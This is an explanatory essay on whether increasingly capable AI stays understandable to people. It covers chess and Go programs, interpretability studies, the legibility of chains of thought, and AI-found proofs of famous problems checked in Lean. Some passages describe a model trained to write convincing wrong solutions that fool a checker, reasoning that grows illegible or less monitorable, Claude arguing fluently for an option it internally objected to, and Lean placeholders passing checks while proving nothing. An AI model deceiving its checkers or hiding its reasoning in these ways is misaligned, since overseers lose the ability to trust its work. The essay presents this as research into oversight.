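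Tablebases contain winning lines that people can barely understand, even though each move is legal and looks ordinary. A spectator can check the legality of each move and knows that White will win, but understands little else. A tablebase holds only a list of results, and some of these endings may have no general idea to find, just as some strings of digits can't be shortened by any method. Programs that rely on something like judgement also have trouble with endings. When Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, it still made mistakes with three and four pieces on the board. If a superintelligence found such a winning line by brute calculation, it might have no better explanation for it than a tablebase provides.

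### Programs that suit weaker partners

Most chess programs aim only to find the strongest move, so it is unsurprising that their play is hard to follow. Hamade and colleagues, in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), instead built programs for versions of chess in which a strong player and a weak one form a team. In "hand and brain", for example, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move for a piece of that type.

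Suppose a sacrifice wins if the next three moves are perfect and loses otherwise, while a quieter move wins 60 per cent of the time whoever plays on. The sacrifice is better for an expert playing alone. But if a partner has to play the three moves and has a 60 per cent chance of finding each one, the sacrifice wins only 0.6³, or about 22 per cent of the time, and the quieter move is much better.

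Ordinary top programs made poor partners because they didn't account for who would play the other moves. Programs built to play with less skilled partners beat a state-of-the-art program based on AlphaZero in the team games, although they were weaker at normal chess. Hamade and colleagues conclude that this compatibility is measurable and distinct from raw strength.

The weaker partners were also programs, and a partner can play on sensibly after a move without knowing the reason for it. Even so, the result suggests that designers can partly control how well others can work with a superior player. Making the player easier to work with also made it weaker, which developers competing to build the most capable machine may be unwilling to accept.

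### Beating a program that plays better

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a superhuman program can win thousands of games without understanding Go better than people do in every respect. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into blunders rather than by playing good Go. Most famously, it slowly surrounded a ring of KataGo's stones while KataGo carried on as if they were safe.

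The trick also worked against other superhuman programs, and versions of KataGo that had trained against it remained vulnerable. Strong human players could learn the method from the examples and use it to win consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo's weakness shows that superiority can be patchy, which a single ranking of minds leaves out. In one kind of position, a person can see a danger that a far stronger player misses. The weakness is also a warning about Vingean uncertainty, since anyone who was confident that KataGo would win because it was stronger would have been wrong. People needed another machine to search for the weakness, which they hadn't found by thinking hard about KataGo. They contributed by understanding what the machine had found.

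### What a board game leaves out

Schut and colleagues could mark a grandmaster's move right or wrong because AlphaZero evaluates chess moves better than any human and the rules define what counts as a win. Economic policy has no such agreed standard, and people might disagree for decades about whether a policy had worked.

The people in these studies had also spent their lives on the game and could draw on centuries of theory. If a machine opened up a new field of science, there would at first be no human experts in it to learn from the machine. A chess program also has no reason to mislead the people who study it. All of its moves are visible, and it can't pursue another goal while appearing to play for a win.

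Skill at a game can also be narrow. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, with a rating of 2,750, but drops closer to amateur level at Chess960, which differs only in shuffling the pieces' starting squares. A superintelligence would, by definition, handle such changes better. Its ideas might draw on many fields at once, so following one of them could require a combination of expertise that no individual has.

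The finding that AlphaZero rediscovered human concepts may carry over better to superintelligent machines. AlphaZero arrived at some of our ideas because it played on the same board, and a machine that builds bridges deals with the same gravity and steel as human engineers. How much this helps us understand a machine depends on how much of its work concerns things people have already had reason to think about, as chess players had thought about king safety for centuries before AlphaZero.

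## How readable language models are as they grow more capable

Unlike a chess program, which only makes moves, a language model writes ordinary English about almost any subject, so people can read the steps it writes on the way to an answer. They can also inspect the numbers inside it, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. If machines are understandable by degrees, both kinds of reading should become gradually harder as models surpass human ability. An early, more hopeful prediction was that networks would first become easier to read.

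### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes the views of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at the AI company OpenAI. Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Olah had sketched a curve of how easy models would be to interpret as they improved. The simplest models are easy to interpret, since anyone can read off how much each input counts. Somewhat larger networks are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled ones. More powerful networks have room for the right concepts and become clearer, and Olah expected this to continue until about human level. He guessed that beyond that level their concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

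Olah's evidence came from image classifiers, where he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He confirmed the summary in the comments on Hubinger's post. When someone asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, he said he could only speculate, but hoped that people could still understand its abstractions with effort. He expected the downward slope to consist of ideas that take "more and more effort to understand". His curve is therefore a version of the view that machines are understandable by degrees, with interpretability rising before it declines.

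Daniel Filan, another commentator, objected about a year later that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find inside a network. People easily understand one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from a brain's wiring. He also knew of no one who had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a Go program, as opposed to watching it play. The later work on AlphaZero did extract ideas from inside a chess program, though only a few.

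Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the rising part of the curve on people. They picked 84 units at random from each of nine image classifiers. A unit is a small part of a network that responds more strongly to some images than to others. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new images would activate it more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should do better than the 50% expected from guessing.

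People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were real photographs. They would get the same score if they knew the answer in 60 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). The score barely depended on a network's size, accuracy or amount of training data. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (Olah's InceptionV1), the oldest of the nine. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret.

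The 80 per cent score also depended on showing people the extremes of a unit's behaviour, and they understood little of the rest. The two test images were those that activated the unit most and least in a very large collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, scores fell sharply, and with artificial images as the examples, they fell almost to chance.

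This is good evidence against the idea that networks become readable just by growing. It doesn't refute Olah's whole curve, because AlexNet wasn't among the nine and the largest network had only 89 million adjustable weights, far fewer than a modern language model. Zimmermann and colleagues also looked at single units, but a network may spread one concept across many. None of the networks was superhuman in general, so the experiment couldn't test the part of the curve where Olah expected alien concepts.

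### Words a model could say but doesn't

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. After the last layer, a fixed table converts the list into a score for every token that could come next. The final list is therefore easy to translate into words, but the lists in the middle layers, where most of the computation happens, are not.

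Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool to translate them, which they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how much a small change to the list at a middle layer would change the final list, at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. If h(ℓ, t) is the list at layer ℓ and token t, the lens for that layer is

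J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and over all t′ ≥ t.

The lens multiplies a middle list by J(ℓ), then applies the model's usual final table to score every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a list has only two numbers, 3 and 1. On average, each unit of the first number adds 3 to the score for "spider" and 1 to the score for "ant", and each unit of the second adds 0 and 4. The lens then gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9 for "spider" and 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7 for "ant", so "spider" ranks higher. Because these effects are averaged over many prompts, the lens picks out words that the list generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not the model is about to say them.

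In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "nine" highly in the middle layers and "seven" highly in later ones, the same order in which a person would do the calculation.

To test whether the model used what the lens read, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport, found "soccer" with the lens, and replaced that part of the list with the part for "rugby". The model then named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

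They also split the model's full internal pattern for a concept into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the pattern, but swapping it worked 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

Typically about 25 lens words were active at once, and together they explained at most a tenth of the variation in the lists. Much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, which other tools can partly read. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part readable with the lens, the model still wrote fluently and judged whether a review was favourable, but it almost entirely failed at questions that required two steps of silent reasoning. The readable part therefore includes much of what we would call thinking, though Anthropic says that most of what a model does makes no use of it.

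The lens leaves much unexplained. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the lens fails there or there is nothing to find. They also can't make sense of some readings from later layers, which might be errors, concepts without a one-token name, or ideas the researchers fail to recognise. Even a clear reading is only a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", and doesn't show how the model relates them.

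Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how any of this changes with a model's size. Larger models were better at holding a requested concept in the readable part, but that result concerns control over what the readable part holds, and larger models might hold more unreadable material too. Nearly all the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

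The lens is also limited to describing a model's state in words the model already has, which came from people. This matters for Olah's prediction because a concept that no human had named would appear as a scatter of loosely related words, or wouldn't appear at all.

### New words for machine concepts

People could respond by inventing new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that humans and machines divide the world up differently and need neologisms for the concepts they don't share. Some would teach a machine a precise human concept, and others would give people a name for a machine's concept. A useful word has to be specific enough to tell the listener something, which "good" is not. It also has to be general enough to use again in other contexts, so a word for one model's exact state at one moment would not qualify.

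Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes repeated answers more varied. People already understood both ideas, so the demonstration is better evidence that machines can learn human concepts than that humans can learn machine concepts. To understand a superintelligence, people would need to learn the machine's concepts.

People may be able to learn new words for machines' concepts, since the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles improved without having a name for what they were learning. Science also often introduces words like "entropy". But students learn what entropy is by solving problems about gases and engines, and memorising the word wouldn't help them. A new name for a machine's concept would likewise be useful only if someone could find examples people can learn from.

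### Whether machine concepts are converging

Humans would need fewer new words if capable minds tended to settle on the same concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are doing this. As image models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though some learned from pictures and others from text. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching the same statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

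The evidence depends on how one measures agreement between models. One method lists each item's nearest neighbours in each of two models and counts how many neighbours the lists share. Another compares the whole pattern of similarities. Suppose one model places "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so they agree perfectly by the first method. But the overall patterns differ, because "dog" is nine times as far from "car" as from "cat" in the first model and only twice as far in the second.

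In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) object that model size can inflate these scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models give 2,304, so larger models have more chances to match well by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model so that they no longer corresponded to those in the other, and measured how high the score still went.

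According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction. Larger models were still more alike in which items they represented as neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

Researchers still disagree about convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical worry that matching patterns may reflect chance correlations rather than a shared grasp of anything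 in the world. The agreement about neighbours has survived the most scrutiny, and it makes completely unrelated systems of concepts unlikely among today's models.

We can infer less from it about whether people can understand those models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if the hypothesis is right and human brains approach the same model of reality, larger language models should resemble recordings of brain activity more closely. But resemblance doesn't guarantee readability, since the image classifiers that behaved most like people were no easier for people to interpret. Machines could also converge on something people can't understand, just as two powerful telescopes can give the same position for a star too faint to see with the naked eye.

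### Training for right answers and training for checkable ones

Many models now write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text produced before the answer. The legibility of this text is how easily people can follow and check it. Legibility may be low when a developer rewards a model only for correct answers, because that training does not reward writing that people can follow.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions looked unlike anything a person would write, and people working under a time limit found them hard to judge. These were problems for children, so the model's solutions had become hard to read even though its ability was not superhuman.

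They then tried training it against a smaller model that acted as a checker. The larger model played two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and in the sneaky role it had to write wrong solutions that the checker would accept. The training repeated two steps:

1. The checker learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples that the larger model wrote in both roles in earlier rounds.
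2. The larger model practises both roles against the new checker. A solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't. Among those that fit, the more convincing one earns more.

Suppose the checker scores one correct solution 0.9, another correct solution 0.4 and a wrong solution 0.95. In the helpful role, the model earns the most reward for the first, less for the second and least for the wrong one, even though the checker scored that one highest. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for the wrong solution.

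Ideally, the outcome would be complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful model always writes correct solutions and the checker always accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could write. These properties deliberately resemble those of interactive proofs, but here both hold only approximately.

As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, although no people had taken part in the training. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that making solutions legible to a small model also made them more legible to humans. If this holds more widely, a developer could use weaker machines to keep a stronger one readable. The method made the model somewhat less accurate, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax".

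The training that made correct solutions clearer also made the sneaky model's errors subtler, so people became worse at spotting them. The training relied on problems with known answers, and nobody has the answers to questions that only a superintelligence could solve.

The problem extends beyond school mathematics. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) examined 14 models that developers had trained to reason by rewarding results. All except Anthropic's Claude models often wrote chains of thought that were hard to follow, then gave perfectly readable answers. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

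The strange passages seem to help models reach correct answers. When Jose allowed a model to use only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent. But when models attempted the same question several times, the less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others. Some of the strange text may therefore be a harmless by-product of training, and accuracy may have fallen only because removing the text disrupted the model.

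It is hard to say how common illegible reasoning is. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes trouble reproducing the behaviour of OpenAI's models in open models, and warns about relying on language models to judge what is legible. A model may easily process text that would baffle a person, or the reverse.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests how well weaker models can use stronger models' reasoning, rather than asking for a judgment of how readable it is. Across 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models, the reasoning of the strongest open models was relatively hard for weaker models to use. This is consistent with understanding declining as the gap in ability grows, although the readers were machines, not people. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra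 was less monitorable.

### Text that people can follow but that leaves things out

Legible reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model did. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, from explainability, which describes how the model reached it. If a student guesses an answer and then writes a correct derivation, the derivation is legible but doesn't explain how she got the answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how hard it still is to say what a chain of thought shows about a model's workings, even after an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

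The Jacobian lens provides some evidence both ways. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the readable part of Claude's internal lists, Claude did much worse on school mathematics problems it had to answer directly, but its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps. They interpret this to mean that Claude writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, a person who reads the text is reading part of the calculation.

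In another experiment, researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made it begin its answer with the option it had ranked lower. In 88 per cent of cases, it then argued for that option. The argument contained no objection, but immediately after the forced choice the lens showed the word "BUT".

This resembles the experiment in which people gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had rejected. Someone reading Claude's argument would follow every sentence and learn nothing about the conflict. She would also need the lens, and even then she wouldn't have a full explanation, because a single word from the lens doesn't tell her what the objection was.

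### Guessing where a model will fail

Most users watch a model answer some questions and guess what else it can do, without ever looking inside it or studying its reasoning. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 kinds of task. People generalised consistently enough that a program could predict their guesses, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern.

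A language model that solves a hard equation may be unable to do long division, an ability we could safely assume in a colleague who solved the same equation. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, particularly when mistakes had serious consequences.

In an invented example, a weak model fails so often that people use it only for questions where it is obviously reliable, and it answers 95 per cent of those correctly. People are so impressed by a stronger model that they use it for almost everything, and it is right 88 per cent of the time. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses ten, the weak model averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points per question. The strong one averages 0.88 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.32, even though it might be the better model on every question.

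Lexin Zhou and colleagues reached a related conclusion a few months later in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), which compared successive models from several developers. The newer models were more accurate overall, but users couldn't rely on them to avoid mistakes at any level of difficulty, as people judge it. The newer models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer to questions they couldn't answer, which older models had often avoided, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

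Both studies used models that are well out of date, and today's models make fewer elementary mistakes. As a model fails less often, people can more easily predict that it will succeed, as they can predict that Deep Blue will win. But they may find it harder to predict which answers will be wrong, because they see fewer failures to learn from. Someone who knows that a model is right 99 times in 100 understands something useful about it but still can't tell which answer to check.

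### Capability or training

Comparing generations of models can't settle whether capability itself makes a model harder to read. A newer model is usually larger, has had more training aimed at results, and works on harder questions, and any of these could be responsible. The best available experiment is the one on school mathematics, in which Kirchner and colleagues started from the same model and the same kind of problem. Changing what they rewarded made the model's solutions harder or easier for people to check, though the legible version was also somewhat less accurate.

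The Claude models, the exception in Jose's sample, stayed readable even though they were among the more capable. Outsiders don't know exactly how these models' training differed, but their readability also shows that advanced reasoning doesn't have to produce unreadable text.

Capability probably matters too. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and the strongest open models were relatively poor at guiding weaker ones. Harder problems need more steps and more background, and training a model to write clearly can't remove that need. In image classifiers, though, single units were no easier to understand in larger or more accurate models, so there is little support for Olah's hope that models would become clearer without special effort.

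To separate the two causes, researchers could train models of several sizes in the same way, give them the same problems, and test how well people follow the solutions. The checker experiments suit this because, as Kirchner and colleagues note, researchers can vary the gap between the model that writes and the one that checks. Until someone runs such a test with problems near the limit of human ability, the data are about as consistent with capability alone gradually reducing legibility as with it having no effect. The data do show that unreadable reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of a superior mind, because a model has already produced it on grade-school arithmetic.

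## Machine-made proofs that mathematicians struggle to follow

In 2026, AI systems began to settle some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and experts complained that they couldn't follow the proofs. These cases are a useful test because a computer can confirm a proof that no person has read. If people can't follow a confirmed proof, the reason isn't that the result is false.

A proof may be hard to follow because it is long, because its author explained it badly, or because it uses ideas the reader doesn't have. Readers can handle a long proof by taking more time or sharing the work, and a badly explained one by rewriting it. Only unfamiliar ideas would suggest a conceptual barrier, and people may still be able to learn them.

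### What Lean checks

The most prominent of these proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is an object that has to fit the statement it proves. For example, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself, so a proof that 6 is even consists of the number 3 and the calculation 3 + 3 = 6. Given 4 instead, Lean calculates that 4 + 4 = 8 and rejects the proof. A proof that two even numbers always have an even sum is a procedure that takes proofs using a and b and produces one using a + b, because (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b). Large proofs combine enormous numbers of such pieces.

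A small part of Lean, called the kernel, makes the final check. It checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine found it, or how. In a talk titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, says that people can also export a proof and check it independently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have rewritten the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Lean does have bugs, and the security company Trail of Bits used one, since patched, to get a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem accepted (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

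Even a correct check of a proof doesn't show that the formal statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction of natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, so a theorem that uses it may not mean what a reader expects. The proof can also have gaps that the check misses. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an automated attempt to put an AI-made proof into Lean. Lean's library lacked the necessary theory, so the system used placeholders that passed the checks "while proving nothing".

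Mathematicians also can't learn from a passed check why the theorem is true. A mathematician who relies on the check is much like the colour-blind woman who became certain that two balls differed but couldn't see how.

### Navier–Stokes: a badly written paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a million-dollar prize for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the proof in 88 hours,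 and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17.

The manuscript is 166 pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says the manuscript is "not written for humans" and complains that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem with AI tools, calls it "a terribly written paper".

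Length can't be the main difficulty, because a few weeks of struggling with 166 pages would be normal even for a human proof. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and, according to Anthropic, took months to verify.

Many of the ideas were already known too. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combined flow breaks down, but the force they needed was not smooth. OpenAI's agents seem to have overcome that last obstacle. That step may contain an unfamiliar idea, but experts complain about the writing. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

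In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reported another problem in October, which is that the Lean code doesn't follow the argument in the paper. To show how this can happen, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it produced a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The check showed that the claim was true but didn't support the argument they had supplied.

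Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes. In one lemma, the paper bounds a solution and its first *m* derivatives using four further derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean proof needs five, so it establishes a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

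This makes the paper harder to learn from, because a reader who gets stuck on a step can't tell whether the step is too difficult for her or wrong. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer could reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they consider harder than the halting problem. But that result concerns texts in general, and they were still able to compare this paper with its code.

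### Yang–Mills: a dispute about what the machine proved

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four known forces of nature. One of the Millennium problems is to prove that the theory makes mathematical sense, or "exists", and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part but withheld the 1,147-page manuscript while a committee of five physicists examined it.

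The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the formal statement matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the long manuscript, which they released in late November after further criticism.

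Length is a larger obstacle here than with Navier–Stokes, but the proof has a familiar starting point. Mint says it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls this one a "very important milestone" and believes that people would have completed a proof by the 1990s if there had been "ten Balabans".

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit says OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official problem excludes unless the solver also establishes properties of the theory. Weak existence means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without learning much about it. Similarly, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some number, but knowing this doesn't tell you which one. Lean can't settle whether Woit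 is right, because people have to decide whether the formal statement captures what the prize problem meant.

Woit later looked through the released manuscript and wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few new ideas. If he is right, readers face a huge amount of bookkeeping in a style physicists have known for forty years. But his reading was early and hostile, and he could easily have missed an unfamiliar idea in 1,147 pages.

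### The Riemann Hypothesis: seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If he was right, we could learn a good deal about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

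The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems that most Lean users build on. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints the joint statement, which gives four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
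3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's exact statement.
4. Several checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that they can't accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and doesn't assume the hypothesis. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes.

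HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, asked himself whether he now understood the claimed proof and answered, "Not yet." He expected that an argument that passed a strict computer check would very probably satisfy him too. The Clay Mathematics Institute still requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it recognises a solution.

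The length was misleading. Alpöge had said that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this a joke and described the Lean code as "full of garbage". A high line count is also little evidence of new ideas. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes Claude's 13-million-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved.

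Much shorter versions appeared within two weeks. The figures in the table come mainly from *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, and from Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Version | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's original Lean code | 17.4 million lines |
| 22 November | Michael Rubinstein's draft explanation, still incomplete | 265 pages |
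| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues' more readable Lean version | About 300,000 lines |
| 25 November | Their compact Lean version | About 76,000 lines |
| By about 1 December | Two step-by-step accounts in ordinary mathematical language | 1,687 and 1,155 pages |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* | 6 pages |

Sernau's team at Anthropic used Claude, and Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems. AI also did much of the work on the two long accounts, which nobody had fully reviewed. Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, built on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says her note leaves out the computational detail to show the central mechanism. Six pages can give a reader the main idea, but they would need much more to check the whole proof.

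Root.cz reports that Rubinstein explained the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, both of which number theorists have studied for well over a century. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. Those requirements conflict. For example, the only whole number between −999 and 999 that is divisible by 1,000 is 0.

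Alpöge did not fully understand the proof when he announced it. He had steered Claude towards the approach, but IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted to a limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, one of the subjects involved. Other mathematicians specialise in that subject, so his difficulty reflects his own training and doesn't show that the material is beyond human minds.

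### Familiar ideas in new combinations

Mathematicians have learned most from results that were short enough to absorb quickly. In August, Claude proved that slightly more than two thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than five twelfths. Anthropic says the result was a by-product of an attempt on the full Riemann hypothesis. Other people soon used it. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof from September and an October paper that raises the proportion to more than 67.35 per cent.

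In November, Ye (2026) gave another proof in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, based on older human papers. Ye asks whether someone could have combined the methods in those papers 26 years before Claude did. If so, the necessary ideas had already been published, but no one had thought to combine them.

Park describes a similar case from May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured a limit. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed the limit, using algebraic number theory, a field that seems to have little to do with points in a plane. Nine mathematicians published an explanation on the same day, after discussing, simplifying and improving the machine's argument.

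People can also check a result easily without learning how someone found it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Alpöge found it with the help of an earlier Claude model. To check it, a mathematician only needs to calculate one determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. These checks don't show how anyone would think of the formulas.

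None of these cases has revealed a concept that mathematicians tried to learn and couldn't. This is limited evidence against a conceptual barrier at the level machines have reached so far. The models learned mathematics from human writing, so it isn't surprising that they use human ideas. People who summarise a long proof also tend to begin with the parts they recognise, and the parts they haven't read could contain stranger ideas. Lean doesn't rule this out, because although every definition in a Lean proof ultimately rests on simpler ones that people wrote, a reader may know all the simple parts and still miss the point of a new combination.

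### Human proofs that few people could follow

Mathematicians had trouble with long or obscure proofs well before these AI systems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that any counterexample must contain one of a large set of arrangements, then used a computer to rule these out. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* reports that confidence grew gradually, helped by a simpler proof that still needed a computer. Mathematicians now understand the strategy well, but they still rely on computers to check the cases.

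The original proof classifying the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, was even longer. It filled more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and probably nobody has read it all. Daniel Gorenstein declared it complete in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with more than 1,200 further pages. A team has been publishing a simplified proof, volume by volume, since 1994. The people who work on the subject can understand it, but they have taken decades to make it intelligible.

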